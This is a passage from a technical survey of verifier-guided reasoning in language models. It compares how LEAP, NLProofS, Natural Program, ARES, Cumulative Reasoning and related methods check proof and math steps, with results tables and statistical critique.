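| Selection-Inference | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.53 ± 0.10 |
| LEAP, original DeBERTa | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.70 ± 0.09 |
| LEAP, retrained DeBERTa | 0.91 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.09 |

The clearest result is the gain over Selection-Inference on long proofs. Selection-Inference was excellent on one-step proofs but close to guessing on five-step proofs, and LEAP's planning recovered much of the loss. Both systems used the same model for deduction, so the difference comes from the choice of premises. Zhao and colleagues stopped asking gpt-3.5-turbo for alternative deductions in this experiment because its first deduction was almost always correct when the selection was correct. This agrees with what Saparov and He found for text-davinci-002.

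The evidence that LEAP outperforms chain of thought on this dataset is weaker than the abstract's phrase "significantly outperforms" suggests. At depth 5, the intervals for full LEAP and chain of thought overlap from 0.64 to 0.75, and the 7-point gap is about the size of its standard error, treating the two samples as independent. The intervals also overlap at depth 3 and are separate only at depth 1, where Selection-Inference did just as well without planning. Overlapping intervals don't show that two methods are equal, and LEAP was ahead at every depth, but 100 problems are too few to establish its lead on long proofs.

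The retrained DeBERTa also helped little in these results, adding only 3 points at depth 5. Zhao and colleagues had changed the scoring too. Because most false goals in PrOntoQA can be disproved, they also rewarded roll-outs that contradicted the goal. This raised accuracy from 0.88 to 0.92 at depth 1 but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.70 at depth 5. They attribute the drop to gpt-3.5-turbo, which tends to make up conclusions in the harder problems that the broader score can then reward. On the longest proofs, the original DeBERTa with the original proof score did as well as the full system.

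In these experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo, rather than DeBERTa, judged whether the finished path proved the goal after the search. Its prompt included a few worked examples. Using GPT-3.5 for this step avoided the need to tune a threshold. It also means that the accuracy figures partly measure how well GPT-3.5 checks its own deductions.

With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3, the family before GPT-3.5, chose the right conclusion more often than the small LEAP did. Zhao and colleagues compared them by turning EntailmentBank into a multiple-choice test with four options. The small LEAP scored 0.88, or 0.63 when the problems contained distractors. It had trained only on problems without distractors, and training with them raised the 0.63 to 0.80. GPT-3 with five examples scored 0.97 without distractors and 0.96 with them, and 0.98 on both with chain of thought. With no examples, it scored 0.72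 and 0.20, the second below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

### NLProofS: scoring the steps instead of the destination

Choosing the right conclusion is much easier than writing the proof. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, prompted two GPT-3.5-era models with seven worked examples to write complete EntailmentBank proofs. text-davinci-002 matched the annotators' proof in 12.3% of the problems and code-davinci-002 in 14.4%. NLProofS, the system the paper introduced, did so in 37.1% of the same problems. This measure also rejects valid proofs that differ from the annotators'.

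NLProofS also used a learned verifier to guide its proof search, a year before LEAP, but its verifier estimates whether a single step is valid from that step's premises and conclusion. This check was necessary because the T5 model that writes the steps can see the goal, which helps it stay relevant but can also lead it to include information from the goal that the premises don't support. In one problem, the goal was that the next new moon will occur on June 30, and the premises stated that a moon phase recurs every 28 days. An earlier system that could also see the goal concluded that the next new moon would come "28 days after June 2", a date not in the premises, while NLProofS concluded that it would come 28 days after the last one.

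Yang and colleagues trained the verifier, a RoBERTa model, on correct steps from EntailmentBank and on bad steps that a program made from them. The program removed a premise, swapped one for a distractor, or copied a premise as the conclusion. The score of a derived statement u is then

score(u) = min(score of the step, scores of its premises),

with given facts scoring 1. A proof is therefore only as good as its weakest step. LEAP's proof score takes a maximum over statements, so one lucky match with the goal is enough, whereas in NLProofS a single bad step can sink the whole proof. The search starts from a quick first proof and repeatedly samples part of what it has built. It generates new steps from there, scores them by averaging the verifier's score with the T5 model's own probability, and replaces a step when it finds a better one. It stops when nothing improves.

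On EntailmentBank with distractors, NLProofS matched the full reference proof on 33.3% of test problems, compared with 27.7% for the best earlier system. Search accounts for little of this gain, since NLProofS scored 31.8% without it and results varied by about 1.5 points between runs. Search had a larger effect on the validity of the generated steps. Yang and colleagues checked 100 steps from each system by hand and judged 77% valid with search, 65% without it, and 43% for a system that writes the whole proof at once.

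The verifier mattered most when goals could be false. EntailmentBank's proof-writing task contains only provable goals. RuleTaker is a set of template-English problems whose goals may be true, false or undecided, and removing the verifier's score there cut answer accuracy from 99.3% to 67.0%. Training a component only on correct proofs doesn't teach it to give bad ones a low score. LEAP's planning had the same difficulty with unprovable goals.

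However, a better verifier alone would not have helped much on EntailmentBank, where the search mostly failed because the right step was never among the candidates. When Yang and colleagues gave the reference steps a perfect score, the share of fully correct proofs rose by less than one point. It rose by 29 points when they added those steps to the candidates.

### Searching with an imperfect checker

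*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of when a fallible verifier can still improve a weak generator. It analyses a simpler procedure than LEAP's, in which a generator proposes the next step and a learned verifier accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the generator tries again, and if it reaches a limit on tries, the system answers "I don't know". The paper distinguishes soundness errors, where the verifier accepts a wrong step, from completeness errors, where it rejects a correct one.

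A generator that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step argument about once in a thousand attempts. With up to 14 tries per step, it will almost certainly produce a correct candidate at every step, but the verifier still has to recognise it. Balcan and colleagues prove that, after successful training, the probability of a wrong argument is at most the verifier's soundness error rate per problem. Completeness errors mainly lead to retries and "I don't know" answers, so false acceptance is the more important error to reduce in this kind of pipeline.

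Eliminating soundness errors completely can cause many false rejections. Suppose exactly one of n possible arguments is wrong and the verifier has to learn which. If it may never accept the wrong argument, it has to reject arguments until it has identified the wrong one, which can take n − 1 false rejections. If it is allowed one soundness error, it can accept every argument until it accepts the wrong one, with no false rejections.

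Their guarantee also requires the verifier to train on the arguments that arise from its own verdicts, including the mistaken ones. A wrong rejection can lead the generator to propose steps that it would never have proposed to a perfect verifier, so transcripts from a perfect verifier may contain no examples of them. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where a verifier trained only on such transcripts must either reject correct steps at a constant rate or accept wrong ones far more often than a verifier trained interactively. LEAP's retraining followed a similar principle, since its bad examples came from its planning search.

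The theorem does not cover LEAP. It assumes that a perfect verifier is among those that can be learned, and that a "correct" step is both valid and makes progress. It also covers accepting or rejecting one step at a time, and Balcan and colleagues list search and backtracking as open questions. Picking the highest-scoring candidate from a large pool is riskier than accepting the first one that passes, because it favours whichever candidate the verifier overrates most.

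Experiments in mathematics show that this risk grows with the size of the search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search beat repeated sampling when the computing budget was small, because it directed effort towards good partial solutions. With a large budget it did worse, because the verifier kept discarding valid paths that repeated sampling would have finished. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, treat each score as the true value of a partial solution plus bias and random noise. As the number of hopeless candidates grows, noise becomes more likely to lift one of them above every promising one. They change the selection rule to keep a varied set of high-scoring candidates instead of only the top few, with the verifier unchanged. This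 improved guided search by 17–35% on average.

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) sample steps instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. Their program samples one next step at a time and accepts it with a probability that depends on two scores. One estimates whether the step is correct, as in NLProofS. The other estimates whether the partial solution can still reach the right answer, which was the purpose of LEAP's roll-outs. Fadeeva and colleagues sampled ten continuations from each partial solution and trained a model to produce this second score by predicting how many would succeed, so the program doesn't have to run roll-outs while solving a problem. The second score can be low for a correct but useless step, such as one that merely restates the problem. The program builds several solutions and takes a majority vote over their answers. Its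 average accuracy was higher than that of ordinary voting and of beam search, which keeps only the top-scoring partial solutions.

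## Natural Program: GPT-3.5 checks its own reasoning one step at a time

LEAP and NLProofS both used a smaller trained model to score their reasoning. Ling and colleagues instead prompted gpt-3.5-turbo to check its own steps, with no extra training. Their method, Natural Program, is a format for chains of thought in which every step names the premises it uses. A script can then extract any step and its premises and send only those to the model to check.

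### Why checking the whole chain failed

Ling and colleagues first tried the simplest approach, which was to give gpt-3.5-turbo a problem and a complete solution and ask whether the reasoning was correct. They tested 50 valid and 50 flawed reasoning chains from each of six datasets. GSM8K and AddSub contain arithmetic word problems, AQuA has harder multiple-choice ones, and MATH has competition problems. Date answers are calendar dates, and Last Letters involves joining the last letters of several words.

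Even with two worked examples in the prompt, one of a correct solution and one of an incorrect one, the model approved nearly every chain. It accepted 97% of the valid chains and caught only 7% of the flawed ones. Its average accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for a checker that always answers "correct".

Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant text was the cause, so they gave the checker less to read. Most statements in a long solution have nothing to do with any particular step, and Shi and colleagues had already shown that irrelevant sentences mislead these models when they solve problems.

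### How the format works

The prompt asks the model to list the statements in the problem with numbers, then to solve the problem in numbered steps that cite earlier lines. The worked example in the prompt is about Alice, who buys five $2 apples at half price and then sells two of them to friends for $1. Slightly shortened, the solution looks like this:

1. Alice gets 5 apples.
2. Each apple costs $2, with 50% off.
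3. Alice sells 2 of the apples for $1.
4. How much money is Alice out?
5. (by 2) Each apple costs $1 after the discount.
6. (by 1 and 5) The five apples cost $5.
7. (by 3) Alice gets $1 back.
8. (by 6 and 7) Alice is out $5 − $1 = $4.
9. (by 4 and 8) The answer is $4.

To check line 6, the program sends the model only lines 1, 5 and 6. To check line 8, it sends lines 6, 7 and 8. If line 6 had wrongly given the cost as $6, the chain would fail at line 6, but "$6 − $1 = $5" would still pass as line 8 because the checker takes the cited premises as given.

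The checking prompt also contains a worked example, which splits the check into three parts. The grounding check looks for the source of every number in the step, the reasoning check tests whether the logic fits the step's purpose, and the calculation check redoes the arithmetic. If any part fails, the verdict is "no". The program counts an unclear reply, such as "not applicable", as "yes", which makes the check slightly more lenient.

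For each problem, the program samples ten chains of reasoning. It generates three verdicts on every step, takes the majority, and keeps a chain only if all its steps pass. The final answer is the most common one among the remaining chains. Ling and colleagues call this unanimity-plurality voting, and suggest answering "unknown" when repeated sampling produces no chain that passes. Checking ten five-step chains takes 150 calls, three for each step.

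### What the step checks caught

People labelled the test cases as valid or flawed. The table compares the step checks with the whole-chain baseline.

| Dataset | Flawed cases caught, whole chain | Valid cases accepted, step by step | Flawed cases caught, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2% | 84% | 84% |
| AQuA | 4% | 72% | 62% |
| MATH | 0% | 70% | 76% |
| AddSub | 6% | 95% | 40% |
| Date | 26% | 90% | 56% |
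| Last Letters | 6% | 96% | 6% |
| Overall | 7% | 85% | 54% |

This is a large improvement, but it varies a lot between datasets, and there was none on Last Letters. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because each step in that task depends on all the earlier ones, so restricting the premises removes very little. The checking prompt may also have contributed, since its grounding and calculation checks are about numbers, which Last Letters problems don't contain.

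The paper describes the flawed cases inconsistently. The description of the experiment mentions 50 flawed chains per dataset, but the captions of the results tables mention 50 flawed steps. This matters because the checker has several chances to say "no" to a flawed chain, including by wrongly rejecting a sound step. If the cases were single steps, the results are not directly comparable with those for whole-chain checking, and the share of flawed chains caught could be higher than 54%. Tests that use single steps throughout, such as those on the FALLACIES dataset, avoid this ambiguity.

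The benefit of checking depends on how often the model reasons correctly. Suppose that 70% of chains are valid. Whole-chain checking accepts 97% of those and 93% of the flawed ones, so about 71% of the accepted chains are valid, barely more than without checking. At the overall rates for step checking, the valid share rises to 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.138), or about 81%. At the GSM8K rates, it reaches 92%. Step checking also discards 15% or 16% of the valid chains.

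Restricting the premises accounts for much of the gain. When the checker went step by step but received every premise and earlier step, its average accuracy was 57%, compared with 69% when it received only the cited ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 60% and 84%. The checker also needed the worked example in its prompt. Without it, average accuracy fell to 53%, and the checker caught only 31% of the flawed cases.

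Extra votes helped much less. On AddSub, going from one verdict per step to ten raised the share of valid cases accepted from 86% to 92%, but the share of flawed cases caught only from 38% to 40%. Voting reduces random mistakes, so this suggests that gpt-3.5-turbo kept approving the same bad steps.

The model misjudged some steps. One step divided 240 hours of work among five house painters, though its only cited premise was the question of how long five people would take. The model correctly labelled 240 as having no source, then passed the step on the grounds that the number had been calculated from another one. In a problem about doughnuts, it wrongly rejected a step for using the number 120, which was in the cited premises.

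Smaller models were worse at checking reasoning. Vicuna-13B, an open model, accepted 84% of valid cases and caught 29% of flawed ones. Ling and colleagues then trained it on 2,000 steps that gpt-3.5-turbo had labelled. After training, it caught 74% of flawed cases but accepted only 58% of valid ones, for an average of 66%.

### Why filtering slightly lowered accuracy

Filtering chains with the checker slightly lowered the accuracy of the final vote on all six datasets, even though a checker that removes more bad chains than good ones should raise it. All the figures below come from votes over ten sampled chains.

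| Dataset | Ordinary chain of thought | Natural Program, no filter | Natural Program, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.62% | 87.05% | 86.01% |
| AQuA | 70.18% | 70.34% | 69.49% |
| MATH | 35.93% | 36.75% | 36.48% |
| AddSub | 92.36% | 93.67% | 93.54% |
| Date | 69.97% | 72.49% | 71.45% |
| Last Letters | 81.60% | 92.98% | 92.60% |

The format itself did not reduce accuracy on most datasets, and it raised accuracy a lot on Last Letters. Where filtering lowered accuracy, the drop was at most about one percentage point.

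Ling and colleagues defend the filter by pointing out that many of the right answers it removed came with incorrect reasoning. In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. gpt-3.5-turbo correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April, but cited only the premise with the difference, not the one with the March figure. The step doesn't follow from the cited premise alone, so the check rejects it and the right answer loses a vote.

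The paper's appendix has data to test this defence on GSM8K. For 91.6% of the problems, the right answer and the most popular wrong answer were more than two votes apart, so filtering was unlikely to change the result. In the remaining problems, 49.4% of the candidate chains reached the right answer. The filter removed 46.2% of these chains but only 40.6% of the wrong-answer chains, so the right answers' share of the vote fell to about 47%.

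Of the chains with correct answers that the filter removed, 76.3% contained incorrect reasoning, and 78.0% of those it kept were sound. By these figures, filtering raised the share of sound chains among all the candidates from about 26% to about 37%. The filter worked by Ling and colleagues' standard, since they were aiming for sound reasoning rather than the highest score.

However, the same figures imply that the filter caught about 75% of the flawed chains with right answers, but only 41% of those with wrong answers. Missing citations may explain part of this gap, because they are easy to catch when the checker receives only the cited lines, and they often don't affect the answer. Catching them helps someone who wants a proof that another person can follow, but a filter that catches wrong answers is more useful to someone who only wants the answer. The 41% is also well below the 84% from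 the GSM8K test, which suggests that the checker was weakest on the problems where the model's own solutions disagreed.

Using the verdicts as weights is gentler than deleting chains. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) did this in *SelfCheck*, which uses GPT-3.5 (version 0301) without worked examples. For each step, the model describes what the step is trying to do and picks out the relevant earlier lines. A separate call then attempts the step again from those lines, without access to the original, and a final call compares the two versions. A solution with a contradictions and b inconclusive comparisons gets the weight

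w = 2 / (1 + e^(a + 0.3b)).

A solution with neither has a weight of 1, one contradiction lowers it to 0.54, and two lower it to 0.24. With two solutions per problem, weighted voting raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.3% on GSM8K and from 59.2% to 64.6% on MathQA, another set of word problems.

Miao and colleagues also compared several checking methods on 100 MathQA questions, scoring each by its average accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. Judging the whole solution at once scored 55.0%, and judging each step with everything before it in context scored 57.2%. Restricting the context and adding an example from Ling and colleagues scored 64.2%, while SelfCheck's method of redoing the step scored 66.7%. The sample is too small to show which of the last two is better, but the results support the main finding that GPT-3.5 checked reasoning more accurately when given less context.

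### Misreadings that pass

Ling and colleagues give an example of an error that their check misses. In a word problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her 27 and 19 more pennies. The question is how many pennies she has now, and the answer is 63. gpt-3.5-turbo treated "pennies" as a unit of money, converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and started from 267.

The arithmetic is correct, and a quarter is worth 25 cents, but the model misunderstood the question. Checking whether the step follows from its premises doesn't test for that. Restricting the premises may make such errors harder to notice, because the checker receives one line about Melanie's coins without the rest of the story.

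The numbered list of premises has a similar weakness. gpt-3.5-turbo also writes this list, but the check covers only the steps that come after it. If the model leaves out a condition or miscopies a number, every later step can still pass the check.

### Finding the premises afterwards

Natural Program can only check reasoning chains written in its own format. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. Their method, PARC, takes an ordinary solution and asks a model which earlier steps each step relies on. It then checks each step's logic against only those premises. Omitting a needed premise does more damage than including an extra one, because the step can't be verified without it. GPT-4o found 94% of the needed premises on GSM8K.

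With the restricted premises, GPT-4o's accuracy at labelling steps on GSM8K rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. As with Natural Program, stricter checking had a drawback. In MATH solutions with correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 of these labels and found problems with five.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that planted errors were easier to detect than natural ones. GPT-4o correctly labelled 86.7% of the steps in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but only 65.2% in solutions where the generating model had made its own mistakes. Tests that rely on planted errors therefore probably overstate how well a checker will work in practice. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) still used the basic approach, with GPT-5 identifying the premises of each step.

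### Steps that rest on earlier errors

Natural Program discards a chain if any step fails, so its result doesn't depend on how the checker judges the steps after a failed one. Those judgments are still important to someone who wants to know which conclusions to trust. Mukherjee and colleagues call a valid step with a false premise an accumulation error, and GPT-4o labelled only 13% of such steps correctly when it was shown the whole solution. PARC raised this to 45% by having a program mark every otherwise correct step that relies on a faulty one as an accumulation error.

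*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem using probabilities. Its system, ARES, evaluates each step using only the given statements and the earlier steps it has accepted. An entailment model, which can be a prompted language model, estimates the probability that the step follows. The program then adds the step to the premises with that probability. It does this for each step in turn and runs through the chain many times. A step's score is its average probability over all the runs.

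Suppose a step has a 60% chance of following from the problem, and the next step always follows if the first is available and never follows otherwise. The first step will enter the pool in about 60% of the runs, so the second also scores about 0.6. Uncertainty about an early step therefore lowers the score of every step that depends on it.

You and colleagues prove how many runs this takes. For m steps, the estimated scores are all within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs N satisfies

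N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

Keeping the error to at most 0.1 with a probability of 90% takes 265 runs for ten steps. Many runs repeat the same combinations of premises, so ARES can reuse earlier results, and it needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of calls. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so ARES will still give a fallacy a high score if the entailment model classifies it as valid every time.

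With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES averaged a macro-F1 of 72.1% over four benchmarks, 8.2 points above the best alternative. Macro-F1 balances missed errors against false alarms and gives sound and unsound steps equal weight. Most of the advantage came from long synthetic chains, where ARES scored 90.3%, compared with 62.8% for a model that judged all the steps together. In one of these chains, a step derives SG from a nonexistent rule, and the next step uses a real rule to derive C6 from SG. The model judging the full chain approved the second step, while ARES rejected both.

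ARES stayed at 89% or above on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. On PRMBench, a collection of mathematical solutions, it scored 64.0%, no better than a plain language-model judge at 64.3%. You et al. attribute this to errors propagating less in natural datasets and to labels that do not always record the errors that do propagate.

### Cheaper checks

Natural Program's checker writes a full explanation for each verdict. In *NCV* (node-wise consistency verification), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the explanations. Their program splits a solution into small claims and asks the model for a yes-or-no verdict on each, given the problem and the claims already verified. The model can write at most four tokens per verdict. The program takes a majority of three verdicts and stops at the first claim that fails.

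They tested this on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. The score, F1, combines accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy at locating errors. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model:

| Method | F1 | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, one explanation | 45.2 | 177.4 |
| Whole solution, vote over eight explanations | 49.3 | 1,619.2 |
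| NCV, three yes-or-no verdicts per claim | 61.4 | 28.1 |

The token counts appear to cover only the model's output. NCV must also resend the problem and the verified claims for each new claim, so the total saving in tokens is probably smaller than the 58-fold difference in the table.

The paper's main results table gives 69.0 for the yes-or-no version, but its two other tables give 61.4 and assign 69.0 to a version that writes explanations for every claim, so the lower figure is safer. The gains also varied by model. NCV beat the vote over eight explanations by 2.1 points with Qwen2.5-72B but did no better with Llama-3.3-70B. Zhang and colleagues still show that a checker can often do without written reasoning if the question is small enough.

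### Where an error shows and where it began

All these methods check forward, from the premises to the step. Forward checking can attribute an error to the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a solution to a medical question about a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 assumes a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 make plausible statements about genes and immune cells, and the error only becomes obvious in step 5, which mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug.

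*Graph of Verification* (2025), a forward checker, wrongly identified step 5 as the source of the error. It checks steps, or blocks of steps, in order of dependency, using premises it has already verified. The mistake would be harmless if the aim were only to reject bad solutions, but a pipeline that tries to repair the solution would rewrite step 5 and leave the real source in place.

Wang and colleagues' method, PRO, checks whether each step follows from the problem and the accepted steps before it, and also whether it could serve as a valid premise for the next step. If the step passes the first check but fails the second, either of the two steps could be at fault, so PRO splits them into smaller pieces and checks again. Once it finds an inconsistency, it prompts a model for a short list of possible sources, rewrites each in turn, and tests whether the rewrite restores consistency. Another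 model call uses this evidence to pick the source.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 450 medical solutions, half of them with a planted error. Using Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 40.0% of the errors, compared with 27.6% for *Graph of Verification*. But it accepted fewer of the correct solutions, 71.1% compared with 81.8%. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, both methods located 68.1% of the errors with this model.

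The clearest support for their explanation comes from an arithmetic task with adjustable depth, run on Llama-3.3-70B. At the shallowest setting, forward checking scored 99.4% and PRO scored 98.4%. At the deepest, PRO led by 56.5% to 46.6%. Both methods got much worse as the chains grew, but looking ahead helped more in longer chains, where an early mistake could pass through more steps before it showed.

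## Cumulative Reasoning: one model as proposer, verifier and reporter

Natural Program checks a finished chain and discards it if any step fails. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cumulative Reasoning With Large Language Models*, moved the check earlier. Their program checks each new statement as soon as the model has written it and keeps only the ones that pass, so a mistake costs one statement instead of a whole chain. The method needs no extra training and no second model, because the same model works under three different prompts:

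- The proposer sees the premises and the hypothesis. It writes one new statement that follows from two premises and should help to settle the hypothesis. The prompt forbids outside knowledge.
- The verifier sees the premises and the new statement, but not the hypothesis, and answers "True" or "False" to whether the deduction is valid.
- The reporter decides whether the statements collected so far are enough to answer, and gives the answer.

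Selection-Inference also added each conclusion to a shared pool that later steps could use, but it didn't check conclusions first. In Cumulative Reasoning, the verifier checks each conclusion before it enters the pool.

### Does Rock have wings?

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an example adapted from FOLIO. The premises are:

1. All monkeys are mammals.
2. Every animal is either a monkey or a bird.
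3. All birds fly.
4. Anything that flies has wings.
5. Rock is an animal but not a mammal.

The question is whether Rock has wings. The derivation takes six steps:

6. (from 1) Anything that is not a mammal is not a monkey.
7. (from 5 and 6) Rock is not a monkey.
8. (from 2 and 5) Rock is a monkey or a bird.
9. (from 7 and 8) Rock is a bird.
10. (from 3 and 9) Rock flies.
11. (from 4 and 10) Rock has wings.

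Premise 5 supports both line 7 and line 8, which together support line 9. The proof is therefore a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows from premises to conclusions with no loops. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method that explores alternative partial solutions as separate branches. A result from one branch is not available in the others. If a search found line 7 on one branch and line 8 on another, it would have to derive one of them again to reach line 9.

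### Results on FOLIO

The main logic test used FOLIO-wiki, a subset of 534 FOLIO problems that people had written from Wikipedia pages. Each hypothesis is true, false or unknown, so guessing scores about 33%. Zhang and colleagues later removed 74 problems they judged faulty, leaving a "curated" set of 460.

| Method | GPT-3.5-turbo, all 534 | GPT-3.5-turbo, curated | GPT-4, all 534 | GPT-4, curated |
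|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 62.92% | 69.57% | 80.52% | 89.57% |
| Chain of thought | 64.61% | 70.65% | 84.46% | 95.00% |
| Majority vote over 16 chains | 63.33% | 69.32% | 85.02% | 96.09% |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 73.03% | 78.70% | 87.45% | 98.04% |

With gpt-3.5-turbo, Cumulative Reasoning solved 45 more of the 534 problems than chain of thought. This gap of 8.4 percentage points is about three times its standard error if we treat the two runs as independent samples. Extra sampling doesn't explain the gap, since a vote over 16 chains did slightly worse than a single chain. With GPT-4, the lead over voting was only 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance.

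These experiments made little use of the graph. The program collected just two screened propositions per problem, too few to write out a derivation like the one about Rock. The reporter had to work out the rest in an ordinary chain of thought, which no verifier checked.

The paper's appendix also includes results from Sun and colleagues, who ran the method independently. Cumulative Reasoning beat Tree of Thoughts by 1.3 to 2.2 points on three logic datasets and tied with it on FOLIO's validation set (69.11% against 69.12%). It visited about 16 or 17 states per problem, compared with 19 to 25 for Tree of Thoughts. On the FOLIO validation set, Cumulative Reasoning beat chain of thought by only 1.5 points, so the large gain in the table may not carry over to other models and other samples of problems.

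### What the verifier contributed

Zhang and colleagues removed two parts of the system to see how much each mattered: the verifier and a mechanism that picks premises at random for the proposer to combine. They tested all four versions with gpt-3.5-turbo on the full FOLIO-wiki set.

| | Random choice of premises | No random choice |
|---|---|---|
| With verifier | 73.03% | 68.73% |
| Without verifier | 64.23% | 67.23% |

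Without the verifier, accuracy fell to 64.23%, slightly below plain chain of thought. So the whole gain depended on screening the propositions, at least when the premises were random.

The version with neither part (bottom row) beat the version that lacked only the verifier by 3 points, although it should have done worst if both parts helped independently. A plausible explanation is that random choice helps only when there is a verifier. Random premises produce more varied propositions, many of them poor, and the verifier screens out the poor ones. Without it, the variety would only lower accuracy. But 3 points is about one standard error with 534 problems, so another run could easily reverse the order of the two bottom figures. The 4.3-point gain from random choice could also be noise. Only the 8.8-point drop from removing the verifier alone is clearly larger than the noise.

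Random choice also works better on FOLIO than it would on problems with more premises. Six premises make only 15 pairs, so a few random draws have a fair chance of finding a useful one. With 25 premises there are 300 pairs, and a system would need something like LEAP's planning.

### The 74 problems that went

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the dataset because GPT-4's score of 87.45% seemed low compared with what people could do. They found 24 problems with wrong labels and 37 that were too ambiguous to have a definite answer. Four more had contradictory or garbled premises. In one mislabeled problem, the dataset marked the hypothesis that Fort Carillon was in Europe as "Unknown", but it is false because the premises place the fort in New France, and therefore outside Europe.

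The other nine problems are more debatable, because the official answer conflicts with common knowledge or depends on it. In one, the premises give the architect Zaha Hadid's date of birth as 31 October 1950, and the hypothesis is that she was born in 1982. The label is "Unknown", since no premise states that a person can be born only once. Most people would answer "False". But the prompts included an instruction not to use outside knowledge, and problems like this one test whether the model follows it.

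The table implies that GPT-4 with Cumulative Reasoning had answered only 16 of the 74 removed problems correctly, or 22%, which is worse than guessing. Wrong labels would produce this pattern, but so would a review that focused mainly on the problems GPT-4 had failed. The 98.04% is therefore less reliable than the comparison between methods. With gpt-3.5-turbo, Cumulative Reasoning's lead over chain of thought was almost the same after the review, at 8 points. With GPT-4, its lead over voting on the curated set was nine problems.

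### Right answers from wrong statements

Some of the paper's examples of success contain statements that the verifier should have rejected. One problem asks whether Allison, who attended Luis's dinner party, has room for broccoli. Everyone at the party has room for dessert, and anyone with room for dessert has room for broccoli, so Allison does. GPT-4 got this right, but one of the two propositions it worked from was that everyone at the party, "including Mauricia", has room for dessert. Under the premises, Mauricia has no room for broccoli, so she has no room for dessert either and cannot have been at the party.

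In another problem, one premise is that a summarisation model is always faithful if it uses content from the input documents. GPT-4 reversed this and kept the proposition that all faithful summarisation models use such content. The answer was still correct because it didn't depend on the reversed proposition.

A competition problem from the MATH dataset shows the same thing. It asks for the smallest possible absolute value of the second coefficient of a polynomial with distinct integer roots, a leading coefficient of 2 and a constant term of 66. The answer is 14, from the roots −11, 3 and 1. GPT-4 with Cumulative Reasoning also answered 14, but from the roots −3, 11 and −1. Those give 2(x + 3)(x − 11)(x + 1), whose constant term is −66. The other two sets of roots it listed have the same fault. The answer was still correct because flipping the sign of every root in the correct set changes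 the constant term to −66 but does not change the absolute value of the second coefficient.

### Why checking each stage should help

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for checking early. Suppose a problem takes two steps. The model gets the first right with probability p₁ and, once the first is right, gets the second right with probability p₂. One option is to make n complete attempts and look for a correct one. The other is to try the first step up to n times, keep a correct version, and then try the second step up to n times. The paper proves that

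1 − (1 − p₁p₂)ⁿ ≤ (1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ)(1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ).

The left side is the chance that at least one complete attempt succeeds, and the right side is the chance that each stage succeeds at least once. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.5 and n = 2, a complete attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, so at least one of two succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. Each stage succeeds at least once in two tries with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so both stages do with probability 0.75² = 0.5625.

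The difference of 0.125 comes from cases where one complete attempt gets only the first step right and the other gets only the second. Together they contain a full solution, but neither is correct as a whole, so the correct steps are wasted. Either attempt can be the one with the correct first step, which gives two cases, each with probability 1/16.

All this assumes that the verifier can tell a correct step from a wrong one. The paper's appendix sets the verifier's accuracy at 100%, but a model that checks its own work is far less accurate. Ling and colleagues' tests of gpt-3.5-turbo allow a rough estimate of the effect. If we put the model's overall rates for step-by-step checking into the same example and let the program keep the first version of each step that passes, the program completes a correct argument only about 33% of the time, completes a wrong one 45% of the time, and runs out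 of tries in the remaining 22%. With a perfect verifier, it would never complete a wrong argument.

Checking by stages is still better. If the same model judges whole chains instead, at the rates Ling and colleagues measured, two complete attempts give a correct argument about 26% of the time and a wrong one about 74% of the time. The direction of the inequality therefore holds in this example, but the advantage now depends on the checker being better at judging individual stages than whole chains. The calculation also assumes that all attempts and verdicts are independent. A model that makes a mistake once may well repeat it on the next attempt and approve it again, which would make both methods worse.

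To rank Cumulative Reasoning above Tree of Thoughts, Zhang and colleagues must also assume that the chance of a correct next step rises as the pool of accepted statements grows. This is plausible if the new statements are useful, but the verifier also accepts valid statements that don't help, and these can become distractors.

Zhang and colleagues added a check on progress for one task, the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, as in (10 − 6) × 5 + 4. One verifier prompt has the model check whether a calculation is correct, and another has it judge whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. GPT-4 solved up to 98 of 100 puzzles this way and visited about 15 states per puzzle, compared with 74 puzzles solved and 62 states visited with Tree of Thoughts.

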